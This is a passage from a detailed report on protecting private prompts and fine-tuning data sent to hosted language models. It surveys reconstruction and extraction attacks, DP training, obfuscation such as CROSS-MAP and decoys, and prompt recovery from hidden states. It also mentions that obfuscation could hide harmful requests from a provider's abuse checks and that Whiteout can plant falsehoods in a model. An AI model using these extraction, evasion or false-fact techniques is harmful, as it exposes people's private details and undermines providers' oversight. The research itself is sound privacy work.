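The passages describe events from before 2017, and Pang and colleagues assume that the models' training data covered them. One passage is about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. The alteration changed "59th edition" to "31st page" and removed the host city, but left "eurovision song", "2014" and "danish". GPT-4 restored the edition, Copenhagen, and the previous year's winning song and singer. Claude 3 Opus also named the three presenters, who were not in the original passage, so their names evidently came from its training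 data.

No model has that kind of information about Maria Kowalska's treatment. The provider's model might restore "chemotherapy" from the surrounding words, but it could not have learned her surname from an encyclopedia. The 94% figure may therefore be a poor guide to private prompts.

Pang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of memory. They fine-tuned smaller models on pairs of altered and original Wikipedia text, then tested them on familiar passages and on passages the models could not have seen. At an ε of 12, the best model, OPT-6.7B, recovered at least one detail in 64% of the passages in each group. Its recall was 19% on the familiar passages and 18% on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers regard this as inconclusive because models of that size are poor at the task in any case. They could not run the comparison on the commercial models because the companies do not publish their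 training data.

The similar scores suggest that these smaller models relied mostly on remaining clues and general knowledge, which would also help to some extent with private text. After fine-tuning on 8,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, OPT-6.7B recovered 17% of the missing details in other Enron emails. The same employees' names recur throughout that collection. A provider that had stored many of the dental chain's letters could have a similar advantage, since an earlier letter might well have included Maria's name.

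### Later attacks and newer models

Meisenbacher and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025), criticise Tong and colleagues for testing only two closely related methods and for relying on BERT. They also object that a fixed ε per word gives a long text a larger total privacy budget than a short one. They instead gave every text in a collection the same total budget and divided it among the text's words.

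The experiments tested four methods, including SanText+ and one by Feyisetan and colleagues, on Yelp reviews, posts from a mental health forum and Enron emails. The attacker gave a language model three pairs of altered and original texts, then asked it to restore the other altered texts. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

The restored texts were nearly always closer in meaning to the originals than the altered texts were. With SanText+ at an average ε of 1 per word, GPT-4o mini raised the similarity score for Yelp reviews from 0.42 to 0.62, where 1 means identical in meaning. But the models also invented stories around wrong words. After heavy noise, GPT-4o mini turned an email about a weekend trip for a friend's birthday into a passage about Collingwood fans, jewellery and a prosciutto party. With much less noise, it kept the names of three friends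 and the destination, mainly because the software had never changed them.

Meisenbacher and colleagues also tested whether software could identify who wrote each text. An attacker who trained the software on ordinary Enron emails identified 12% of the writers when the emails had been processed with Feyisetan and colleagues' method at an ε of 10, and 23% once GPT-4o mini had cleaned them up. For an attacker who trained it instead on emails processed in the same way, the clean-up reduced the share from 28% to 26%. The cleaned text presumably looks more like the ordinary emails that the first attacker used for training, but GPT-4o mini also overwrites some of the writer's style.

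These datasets are public too, so the models may have seen the originals in training. Meisenbacher and colleagues warn that this could have skewed their results.

Newer and larger models generally recovered more in Pang and colleagues' tests, but not always. Recall at an ε of 12 rose from 32% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-4o, but at an ε of 8, GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4. None of the later studies repeats the test on the same passages with a 2026 model.

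*SpliTEE* (2026) provides the closest evidence, although it concerns noise in a model's internal numbers rather than in words. The attacker reconstructed prompts from those numbers, then used GPT-5.4 to repair the result. Without noise, the repair raised the share of correct tokens from 72% to 89%. At an ε of 1, it raised the share only from 13% to 15%, which is below the roughly 22% of tokens that unrelated prompts had in common. A better model can infer more from the remaining clues, but it cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed.

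Asking the same model to try again recovers few additional sensitive words. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues had GPT-4o mini restore its own output a second time, the share of sensitive words it recovered at an ε of 5.5 rose from 17.9% to 19.3%. Across all settings, 98.7% of the newly restored words were ordinary words.

### At what ε the attacks stop working

Methods have no common threshold, because the same ε protects text differently in each. In randomised response with k candidates, the true item is more likely to be kept than replaced once ε exceeds ln(k − 1). This threshold is 2.9 for a list of 20 words, 4.5 for the 94 characters of the letter-scrambling method, and 11.3 for a vocabulary of 80,000 words.

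At an ε of 4, the attacks recovered about 1% of the missing details with Feyisetan and colleagues' method, and almost no sensitive words when letters were scrambled. With SanText+, they still recovered about a fifth of the sensitive words at an ε of 2. These settings stop particular attacks on particular texts, and the safest settings also make the text very hard to use.

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert et al., 2026) proposes comparing methods by attacking them instead of by their stated ε. The attacker receives an altered text and a list of possible originals, and has to pick the right one. One version asks a language model to choose, while the other picks the candidate whose embedding is closest to that of the altered text. Picking from a list is easier than rebuilding a text from nothing, and it stays close to the formal definition of DP.

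Li and colleagues tested six text-rewriting methods. At an ε of 1,000, DP-Prompt repeated almost word for word a product reviewer's request not to share their name or email address, while DP-BART produced text unrelated to the review. At an ε of 10, DP-Prompt produced a string of unrelated words and DP-BART produced nothing. DP-BART leaked almost nothing in the audit, but a manager who sent its output to an assistant would not get a usable letter.

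### Defences

Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest using the attack as a defence. The user alters the text at a fairly low ε, has a language model rewrite it into fluent prose, and sends only the rewritten version. The rewriting does not weaken the DP guarantee, because it uses only the altered text. It also changes the length of the text, which word-by-word replacement would otherwise reveal.

GPT-4o mini rewrote Yelp reviews that had already been altered with Feyisetan and colleagues' method. The rewriting lowered the share of authors that a well-informed attacker could identify from 74% to 26% at an ε of 1, from 76% to 51% at 10, and from 84% to 77% at 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash generally gave weaker protection in these tests, and the researchers advise trying several models before choosing one.

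Rewriting made the text less useful. On the mental health posts at an ε of 1, software that sorted them by condition was right 63% of the time before GPT-4o mini rewrote them and 54% afterwards. A letter would probably lose more of its usefulness, since it depends on particular facts. The manager might send a fluent request that gets the employee, what they are starting and the start date wrong.

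Pang and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen material from a trained model. This might stop a model from reciting a Wikipedia passage, but the prompts here were never in its training data. Unlearning would also depend on the provider, from whom the user is trying to hide the text.

*NOIR* (2026), a system for generating code, calculates an upper limit on the probability that the provider can reconstruct a prompt. The limit depends on ε, the vocabulary size, the prompt length and the share of tokens that counts as a reconstruction. It also allows for an attacker who uses the tokens already recovered to guess the next one. Such a limit is closer to what a user wants to know than an ε for each word. It falls as prompts get longer, because recovering a given share of a long prompt requires more correct guesses. But a provider that recovered only "orthodontist",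 "Leeds" and "chemotherapy" from a long letter would have far less than the share most thresholds require, and would still know enough to look for Maria.

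## Instruction data uploaded for fine-tuning

If the dental chain in Leeds uploaded several hundred old letters to fine-tune a model in its house style, the provider would hold the raw letters, and the finished model might repeat parts of them to its users.

### What a record contains

Instruction data usually takes the form of a text file in which each line is one record, a request paired with the desired answer. The request in one of the chain's records might be to write to a patient's father about paying in instalments. The answer would be the letter that the clinic sent:

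> Dear Mr Hughes, I was sorry to hear that you lost your job in May. You can pay the £1,840 still owing for Ella's brace at £80 a month. I will ring you on 0113 496 0172 on Friday to arrange it.

Mr Hughes is fictional. The chain wants the model to learn the letter's tone, which doesn't depend on his phone number, his debt or his daughter's treatment.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, says a file needs at least 10 records and that 50 well-made ones are a good start. It recommends making examples as realistic as possible, for instance by using historical or logged data. This advice is sensible for quality, but it encourages firms to upload real correspondence.

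The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and starts a training job, which goes through the whole file several times. After each pass, called an epoch, OpenAI saves a complete copy of the model and keeps the last three. Customers can return to an earlier copy if the later ones have started to memorise the records. One upload can therefore leave behind a file and several working models trained on it.

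### Storage, access and deletion

OpenAI keeps training files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, although the customer can set a file to expire automatically. Zero data retention doesn't cover fine-tuning, so OpenAI will still store the letters a firm uploads for it, even if the firm has negotiated zero data retention for ordinary API requests.

Microsoft offers fine-tuning through Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud that also hosts OpenAI's models. OpenAI cannot see training data uploaded there.

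| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Training file | Stays until the customer deletes it or it expires | Customer can delete it at any time |
| Who can use the tuned model | Only the customer | Only the customer |
| Training the provider's general models | Not by default | Not without the customer's permission |
| Encryption of stored data | Yes | Yes, with the option of the customer's own key |
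| Shutdown of tuned GPT-4o models | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |

As with consumer chats, some OpenAI employees and outside contractors may access stored API data, according to terms recorded in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' policies. Microsoft's account of human review covers the prompts and replies of models in use, which authorised employees may read if its monitoring has flagged them and a manager approves the request. Even when a customer uses its own encryption key, the service has to decrypt the letters to train on them.

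Fireworks AI offers an interface that does not require a stored training file. The customer converts the text to tokens on its own machine and sends them in batches as training proceeds. This reduces what an intruder could find later, but tokens only encode the text as numbers, and anyone with the model's vocabulary can decode them.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, so the dental chain could not start there now. Remaining active customers will be unable to start jobs from 6 January 2027. Firms that have already used the service should check for old files, because the retention terms leave deletion to the customer even when the tuned model no longer works.

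### Why models repeat some records

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in a record more probable given the tokens before it. Many letters contain "I was sorry to hear", so the model can learn that phrase as a general pattern. No pattern in the other letters predicts that Mr Hughes's number ends in 0172, so the model can reproduce those digits reliably only by storing them in connection with the words around them.

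Repetition strengthens that connection, since every copy of the record adjusts the parameters in the same direction, and every epoch repeats the adjustment. Unusual records can also have a strong effect. The model predicts them badly at first, which makes the adjustment large, and few other records counteract it.

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) recounts how a team in 2019 planted made-up secrets, known as canaries, in training data and tested whether a model would reveal them. By 2021, researchers had extracted real personal information from language models. Work in 2022 found that models reproduced repeated passages more often and that removing duplicates reduced the risk. But if the clinic had sent Mr Hughes ten different letters, software that deletes identical records would leave his phone number in all ten.

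A memorised detail can appear in a model's output without an attack. An employee who asks the tuned model for a letter about instalments could receive a draft with Mr Hughes's number in it. Only the chain can use the model, so its own staff are the most likely to see the number, including some who have no access to patients' accounts. If the chain put the model behind a chatbot on its website, strangers could also try to extract the number.

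To measure extraction, testers give the model the words that come before a secret and check whether the secret appears in the continuation. They may use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They may also draw several random continuations, which can reveal a detail that greedy decoding misses. The extraction rate is the number of secrets recovered divided by the number tested.

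Membership inference is an easier test that checks only whether a record was in the training data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) examined whether membership inference scores could predict which details a model would reveal. The best of them reached only 0.69 overall, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. A firm therefore has to test for extraction directly. Even then, a test for exact wording can miss a fact, such as which clinician had cancer, that the model would reveal in answer to an ordinary question.

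### Measured leakage

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, with one to two billion parameters each, on 75,000 ordinary examples plus records containing 800 different email addresses and phone numbers. Each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times, and training lasted three epochs.

At ten repetitions, greedy decoding recovered 88% of the details from Gemma 2 2B and 64% from Llama 3.2 1B, but almost none from Gemma 3 1B. At 50 repetitions, it recovered 62% from Gemma 3 1B. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the number of copies, and a firm would struggle to know in advance how easily details could be extracted from its model.

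Each group contained different details, so some might have been easier to memorise. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details at each level of repetition. The extraction rate rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the exact words before each secret. The ordinary training data also included a task that required the model to find and output personal details, so a model trained only to write polite letters might reveal less. On the other hand, ten repetitions isn't many for a phone number in years of correspondence.

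*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic records, 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. Personal names appeared only in the models' input, not in the follow-up plans they were trained to write.

The attacker supplied the 50 tokens before each name and, in a stronger version, the name's first letter. With that letter, Llama 3.2 1B produced the right name 91 times after fine-tuning, up from 25 before. But both versions recovered only 15 different names, and the total averaged about 46 when the researchers repeated the training. The original model had presumably never seen these private records, so its 25 successes were probably guesses at common names. The experiment is evidence of some leakage from the input half of a record, but much less than in Noor and colleagues' tests.

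Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. The tests with planted details showed that repeating a detail makes it riskier when everything else stays the same, but in real documents, repeated names also differ in other ways. For example, names in page headers appeared often but were useless for writing the plans, and the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times as high. Counting names in a file is therefore a poor way to predict which will leak.

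Larger models can leak too. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, which can fill gaps in a text as well as continue it. Before the model was fine-tuned on the Enron emails, almost none of the personal details it produced in the attacks were correct. After five epochs of fine-tuning, 18% to 35% were correct, depending on the attack.

Further training can make a model leak more personal data even if the new data contains none. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) rewarded three models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, for answering harmless factual questions correctly. Enron email addresses that the models had memorised earlier became easier to extract. No addresses that the models had never seen were extracted, so better guessing cannot explain the result. A firm that tests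 its tuned model for leakage should repeat the test after any further training.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy suits training better than it suits a single prompt, because training combines many records. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a small batch of records and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that specifies how to change each parameter to fit the batch better. DP-SGD changes this procedure:

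1. The software picks a random batch and calculates a separate gradient g_i for each record.
2. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that exceeds a limit C down to that limit. This step is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total.
4. It divides the result by the batch size B and uses it to update the model.
5. A privacy accountant, a program that tracks the total privacy loss, works out how much of the budget the training has used.

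The gradient for one update is:

(1/B) × [Σ g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise]

If the clipping threshold C is 1, clipping leaves a routine letter's gradient of length 0.5 unchanged but scales an unusual letter's gradient of length 8 down to 1. This limits the influence of the records that a model is most likely to memorise after seeing them once.

The noise hides what is left of each record's influence. For a single noisy total, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give a standard formula for the spread of the noise, which here becomes C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where C is the most that any one letter can contribute. With an ε of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the spread is about 4.8C. But if all the letters in a batch of 64 pushed the model in the same direction, they could contribute up to 64C. The model can therefore still learn the clinic's usual phrasing, while the noise hides a phone number that appears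 in one letter.

Noor and colleagues' training used roughly 3,900 such updates. If each had an ε of 1, adding these would give a total of 3,900. Privacy accounting gives a much lower provable total, because any one record is used in only about one update in 1,300 and an observer doesn't know which ones. Noor and colleagues set the noise so that the total ε was 5.

With DP-SGD, none of 9,600 greedy attempts recovered an email address or phone number from any of the four models. Ten random continuations per detail recovered none either. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. At 50 repetitions, Llama 3.2 1B still revealed every detail, and Gemma 3 1B revealed 83%, more than it did after ordinary training.

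The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it is defined for a single record. If a phone number appears in ten records, the privacy budget for that number rises from 5 to 50. With fifty records it rises to 250, which guarantees almost nothing. The absence of leaks at 50 repetitions is good evidence that the model resists the attacks Noor and colleagues tried, but the formula doesn't guarantee that result. The chain would get a more meaningful guarantee by treating all the letters about one patient as a single unit, though this would require more noise.

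The protection made the models less accurate. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 90% to 78% at sorting news articles and from 79% to 47% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the second task, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 74%, while VaultGemma 1B scored 32%, no better than guessing among the three possible answers. A chain with a few hundred letters would probably get worse results, because each letter makes up a larger share of the data and hiding it takes more noise.

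DP training gave less consistent results on the German hospital records. When given the first letter of each name, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced 50 correct names after DP training and 48 after ordinary fine-tuning. The original model had produced 83 without any training on those records, so many of the 50 were probably guesses, which DP does not prevent.

DP-SGD protects the people in the records from anyone who queries the finished model or obtains a copy of it. It does not protect them from a provider that runs the training, because the training software calculates the gradients from the raw records. If the chain used DP-SGD on a provider's servers, a provider employee with access to the uploaded file could still read about Mr Hughes's debt. The training settings in OpenAI's guide cover epochs, batch size and learning rate, but not clipping or noise, so the chain would need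 another service, or its own computers, to use DP-SGD.

### Synthetic records made before the upload

A firm can also use DP earlier, to produce artificial records that it uploads in place of the real ones. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this idea in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, for providers that train on their users' requests. They were concerned about the human annotators who read those requests to prepare them for training. DP-SGD cannot protect users from these annotators because it is applied during training, after the requests have been read. For the same reason, it could not have kept ChatGPT users' prompts from the OpenAI contractors who read them.

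One method uses differential privacy (DP) to fine-tune a model on real instructions so that it can generate synthetic ones. It then filters the output so that the mix of synthetic instructions resembles the real mix. Annotators and the final model receive only the synthetic set. After the generator has been trained with DP, producing more text with it uses no more of the privacy budget, but any filtering step that uses the real data must also be differentially private.

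Yu and colleagues report that models trained on the synthetic instructions performed about as well as those trained on real ones, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their models also outperformed Vicuna, a leading open model of the time. The later tests on medical notes were less encouraging, as DP synthetic records no longer helped a model answer exam questions. Ordinary instructions may be easier to replace because a request to shorten an email can train a model well whatever the email is about, whereas an exam question about a patient depends on that patient's details.

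In Yu and colleagues' setting, the provider still holds the original requests. To protect its data from the provider, the dental chain would have to run the generator itself. It could fine-tune a small downloadable model on its letters with DP-SGD, use it to generate new requests and letters, and upload only those. The DP guarantee would then also limit what the provider could learn from the upload about any one real letter.

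This requires suitable hardware, someone who can set up DP training, and an extra model used only to generate training data. That model would have to imitate the letters as well as the requests, because the letters contain the chain's house style. With only a few hundred originals, the noise might remove much of that style.

A small firm has a simpler option if 50 good records are enough to start with. An employee could write 50 letters to invented patients, or replace the details in 50 real ones and have a colleague check them. An unusual story could still identify someone, but two people can read 50 letters carefully, which they could not do with years of correspondence or every prompt the staff send.

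### Overwriting a leaked fact

Some methods try to stop a model from revealing details it has already memorised. Szep and colleagues trained their models to prefer passages with masked personal details over the originals. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the number of correct names from 48 to 3, far fewer than the original model had guessed. The trained model had apparently become less likely to write names at all. That may suit a hospital's follow-up plans, but it could cause problems in a program that writes letters.

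*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the University of Chicago that instead replaces one fact about one person with a false one. Whiteout is meant for people who discover that a model discloses their birthday, email address or home address. The model's owner picks a false value, such as an address that doesn't exist, and has the model write about ten varied sentences that state it. Ordinary fine-tuning on those sentences overwrites the link between the person and the true value.

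The researchers tested six downloadable models on details about real and invented people. The models revealed the true value in at least 88% of direct queries before the change and in none afterwards. In a separate test, ten sentences were enough to overwrite a fact that had appeared in 1,000 training examples, but a fact that had appeared in 10,000 needed 100 sentences.

Whiteout also worked on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and cost about $0.14 per fact. That test covered only the birthdays of four famous people and the addresses of two public buildings, because the model already refused to give out home addresses.

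Scores on general reasoning tests changed little. Three older methods also stopped the leaks but did serious damage. One cut Llama 3.2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 0.71 to 0.32. However, Ha and colleagues ran these methods without the extra training data that can help preserve a model's other knowledge, so the comparison favours Whiteout.

The true values also stayed hidden when an attacker asked repeatedly for a different answer, supplied part of the value or compressed the model. Retraining the model on four of five overwritten facts did not bring back the fifth. The tests did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that made memorised Enron addresses easier to extract.

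Whiteout depends on someone noticing the leak, asking for the change and disclosing the true value to whoever verifies the request. Maria and Mr Hughes would probably not know that the chain had uploaded letters about them. The tests also did not cover facts such as an illness or a debt. Replacing "chemotherapy" with another treatment would give Maria a false medical history, and a wrong phone number in a letter could send Mr Hughes's private business to a stranger.

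The same technique can plant falsehoods. With five sentences, the researchers made two models give a Salt Lake City address for the White House. OpenAI's filters rejected some of their training data, including a false birthday for Hillary Clinton, but nobody can impose such a filter on models that people run on their own computers.

Even a successful change affects only the copy of the model that receives the new training. If the chain used it to hide Mr Hughes's phone number, the original letter would remain in the uploaded file, and the earlier saved versions of the model could still reveal the number. The chain would have to delete those too.

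## Obfuscated prompts and hidden representations

Obfuscation is meant to make the whole prompt hard for the provider to read, whereas sanitisation and word replacement leave the remaining text readable.

An obfuscated prompt has to hide the user's request from the provider's staff but not from its model. If the model understands the prompt well enough to answer it, the staff could ask the same model to explain it. A secret kept on the user's device, such as a list of replacement words, can prevent this, but only if the model can answer without the secret and nobody can recover the request without it.

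| Disguise | What the provider receives | What the user keeps secret | Mathematical guarantee | Usable with an ordinary chat website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols or another subject's vocabulary | Altered text | The list of replacements, if there is one | No | Yes |
| Decoys | Several requests, or one mixed with dummy text | Which part is real | Only with suitable random noise | Some methods |
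| Embeddings or intermediate states | Lists of numbers | The original words | Only with suitable random noise | No |
| Shuffled states | Numbers in a scrambled order | The original order | No | No |

A chat website accepts text and files, but not the numbers a model computes internally. Methods that send these numbers therefore work only if the provider changes its service and, often, shares part of its model with users.

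### Symbols and substitute subjects

EmojiPrompt, a method from 2024, rewrites prompts with emoji and other symbols. "Orthodontist" might become a tooth, and "chemotherapy" a syringe and a hospital. Someone skimming a log could miss the meaning, but no secret is needed to decode it. The hosted model must be able to interpret the symbols to write the manager's letter, so the provider could also use it to translate them.

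*LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (Mao and Zhao, 2026) describes CROSS-MAP, a system that moves a text into an unrelated subject while preserving its structure, so "the thief robs the bank" might become "the waiter wipes the table". A model on the user's device writes the new text and a dictionary of the replacements. Only the new text goes to the provider. A second local model then uses the dictionary to translate the reply back.

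The manager's request might become:

> I run a group of bus depots in Norwich with 60 vehicles. Bus 14, nine years old, our only double-decker, starts an engine rebuild on 9 June. Draft a notice agreeing its reduced hours.

The hosted model can answer this without knowing that "Bus 14" stands for Maria Kowalska. Asking it to decode the request would reveal little, because the substituted words could stand for many different things.

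CROSS-MAP worked well on questions about a given passage. On one standard test, the restored replies contained the right answer 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the original text. Across four sets of questions, 3.1% of the sensitive phrases survived in the disguised text, compared with 63.1% for an earlier method that replaces details without changing the subject. GPT-4 correctly inferred personal attributes from synthetic posts 8% of the time after CROSS-MAP and 42% after repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker.

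Another test is less informative because it used a weak attack. With 50 guesses per phrase, the attacker recovered at most 1.5% of the protected phrases. The same attack recovered only 16% to 41% of them from unaltered text.

Mao and Zhao also gave an attacker the rewriting model and part of the dictionary. The attacker guessed the original text, ran the guess through the model and checked whether the result resembled the disguised text. On a scale where 1 means identical, its reconstructions scored 0.33 for similarity in meaning to the original with 10% of the dictionary, and 0.87 with 90%. The attacker used a model with three billion parameters, and a provider could use a far stronger one.

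CROSS-MAP writes a new dictionary for each text, which makes it harder for a provider to collect entries over time. But a long conversation would need consistent replacements, and each message would give the provider more evidence about what they stand for. If the provider also knows from the account that the customer runs dental clinics, it could guess that the "only double-decker" stands for the only member of staff who does a particular job.

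There is no proven limit on what such an attacker can learn. Mao and Zhao prove that changing a text's subject can balance privacy and usefulness better than keeping it, but their proof assumes that the text's meaning and structure are independent, which is rarely true of real prose.

The method is also untested on the manager's task, since Mao and Zhao leave the drafting of sensitive emails to future work. A notice about a bus would contain no expressions of sympathy for the local model to translate back. If the manager asked what an employer owes someone with cancer, disguising the question as one about an engine rebuild would remove the legal issue, so the answer would not be useful. Mao and Zhao acknowledge that the disguise could also hide harmful requests from the provider's abuse checks.

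### Hiding a request among decoys

The user's software can instead send the real request along with several invented ones, or decoys, and discard the replies to the decoys. With nine decoys, a provider that could not tell which request was real would have a one in ten chance of picking it. In practice, the provider could rule out decoys that did not fit the account's earlier conversations. If Maria came up again the following week and the invented employees did not, it could probably rule out the remaining decoys.

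*Privacy-Preserving Language Model Inference with Instance Obfuscation* (2024) mixes the real input with dummy text in a single request, for tasks in which a model assigns a label such as "urgent" or "not urgent". The dummy text influences the label, so the provider does not learn the true decision either. The method does not extend to drafting a letter, where there is no single label to recover.

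LatticeGen hides generated text as well. At each position, the user's device mixes the real word with false ones, and the provider calculates possible next words for the combinations. The device chooses the next word, so the provider has to offer a special interface.

The most recent of these methods combines decoys with differential privacy. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ask in the Crowd*, describe a system called DP-SPD, which works as follows:

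1. The user's software splits the request into a beginning and an ending.
2. It adds random noise to the embeddings of the beginning.
3. A small local model reads the noisy beginning and writes several plausible false endings.
4. The software adds noise to the real ending and the false ones, shuffles them and sends them all.
5. It remembers the position of the real ending and keeps only that reply.

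Every version has the same beginning, so the provider's server can save computation by processing that part only once. But the decoys hide only the ending. If the manager's request were split after "our only orthodontist", every version would start with the same description of Maria, and only noise would protect that description.

DP-SPD can send the noisy embeddings directly if the provider accepts them. With an ordinary API, it first converts each embedding to the nearest word, so the real request arrives with some of its words replaced, much as in Feyisetan and colleagues' method.

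Its guarantee is a form of metric DP, and Liu, Guo and colleagues prove that shuffling can strengthen it. For two endings a distance c apart, k decoys, noise set by ε and a small failure probability δ, the improved budget is:

ε″ = (1/c) × ln[1 + ((e^(cε) − 1)/(e^(cε) + 1)) × (8√(e^ε ln(4/δ))/√(k + 1) + 8e^ε/(k + 1))]

With only a few decoys, the formula gives no better guarantee than the noise alone. If ε and c are both 1 and δ is 1 in 100,000, nine decoys give an ε″ of about 2.2, which is worse than the 1 that the noise already guarantees. The software would need more than 170 decoys before shuffling improved the guarantee. A few decoys may still confuse a real provider, but the proof does not establish that.

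The guarantee for a whole request also covers only pairs of requests that differ in the beginning or the ending, but not both. Replacing Maria with another employee could change both, and the two privacy budgets would then add up.

### Turning numbers back into words

A language model passes each token's embedding through dozens of layers, which use the surrounding text to update the numbers in the embedding. Each layer's output is called an intermediate state, or hidden state. In split inference, the user's device runs the first part of the model and sends the resulting numbers to the provider, which runs the rest.

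A human reader can't interpret the numbers, but software can often turn them back into text. An attacker runs a large amount of public text through the same embedding model, then trains a second model to recover the text from the numbers. Its first guess may capture the subject but get many words wrong. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) added a way to correct the guess. The attacker embeds the guess, compares the result with the numbers it is trying to decode, and has the model revise the guess to bring the two closer, repeating this several times.

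Morris and colleagues worked with a single list of numbers for a whole text. Split inference usually sends one list for every token, which gives an attacker much more information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a standard model starts from random parameters and trains in the usual way, the probability that two different prompts produce exactly the same internal states is zero. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no matches.

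The proof means the states determine the prompt, and the researchers also found a fast way to recover it. In most chat models, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and those before it. An attacker can therefore test candidates for the first token until the numbers match, then move on to the second. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 40-token prompt needs at most about five million tests, instead of one for each of the 128,000⁴⁰ possible prompts. The researchers' search needed far fewer because it tried the most likely candidates first.

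The attack recovered all 100 of its 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, in an average of 28 seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts, also without error, in about nine minutes each. The attacker needs a copy of the model and each token's hidden representation at one layer. In principle, the last token's representation alone is enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering prompts from it to future work.

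A provider that runs split inference normally has everything this attack requires. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing internal states should have the same data protection duties as one storing the prompts.

Other attacks work under tighter restrictions on the attacker. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports more than 90% accuracy for two attacks and more than 50% in most cases for a third. Early layers were easier to decode than later ones, but running more layers on the user's device is not a reliable defence (*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2025).

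### Adding noise to the numbers

Enough random noise can stop exact recovery. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their method still works if the noise at each position is less than half the distance between the two most similar candidates. A defence has to add more noise than that without making the numbers useless to the provider's model.

DP-Forward adds differentially private noise to the numbers that represent the text as the model processes them. Split-and-Denoise runs the embedding layer on the user's device, adds noise there and uses a separate model to correct some of the errors this causes. TextObfuscator trains the model to represent words with similar roles by similar numbers, then adds noise to make those words harder to tell apart.

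Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, propose PPFT, a system in which the provider never receives the prompt as text. A small model on the user's device converts the prompt into numbers, averages them in groups of four tokens and adds noise. The researchers train the provider's model to work with these noisy averages.

PPFT was tested on synthetic medical and legal questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the provider's model. The table shows the share of correct answers.

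| Method | Medical questions, first set | Medical questions, second set | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPFT without noise | 93% | 90% | 95% |
| PPFT | 59% | 70% | 90% |
| PrivacyRestore | 58% | 54% | 78% |
| Paraphrasing | 46% | 29% | 37% |
| Word replacement with metric DP | 23% | 35% | 25% |

PrivacyRestore removes sensitive phrases from the prompt and sends a single noisy list of numbers in their place. PPFT scored higher on all three datasets, but the noise still lowered its score on the first medical dataset by 34 percentage points, which is a serious loss for diagnosis.

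The comparison with word replacement is also unfair. Yoon and colleagues gave every method a nominal budget of 150, but word replacement had to divide it among all the words in a prompt, whereas PPFT could use the full 150 for each group of four tokens. A 106-token prompt has 27 such groups.

Even for one group, a privacy budget of 150 guarantees almost nothing. Changing one word can also affect several groups, because the numbers for each token depend on its context. PPFT has a formal guarantee, but at this setting the evidence for its privacy comes from the attacks the researchers tried.

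They scored these attacks with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the same order in the reconstruction. A perfect copy scores 1. At the noise level used for the table, the basic attacker scored below 0.25 on the first medical set. It recovered about 1% of patients' medical histories and 10% of their symptoms.

An attacker trained on noisy examples scored 0.44. Another scored 0.39 using a model already trained to process PPFT's numbers, as the provider's model would be. These scores overstate how much the attackers recovered, because the prompts follow a template. The reconstructions often repeated phrases such as "presents the symptoms of" but gave the wrong age and illness. However, the basic and noise-trained attackers both used GPT-2 Medium, and a real provider could train a much larger model on noisy examples.

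Tests of *PrivacyRestore* (2024) show how much the choice of attacker and noise can matter. The paper reported attack scores below 0.09 with an ε of up to 2.01. The attacker that Yoon and colleagues trained on noisy examples scored up to 0.72 against it at an ε of 75. These results do not contradict each other, but they describe different levels of protection.

PPFT averages the numbers over groups of tokens as well as adding noise, and larger groups make reconstruction harder. With groups of 16 tokens, the noise-trained attacker's score fell from 0.44 to 0.18. But larger groups reduced the share of correct answers on the legal questions from 90% to 76%.

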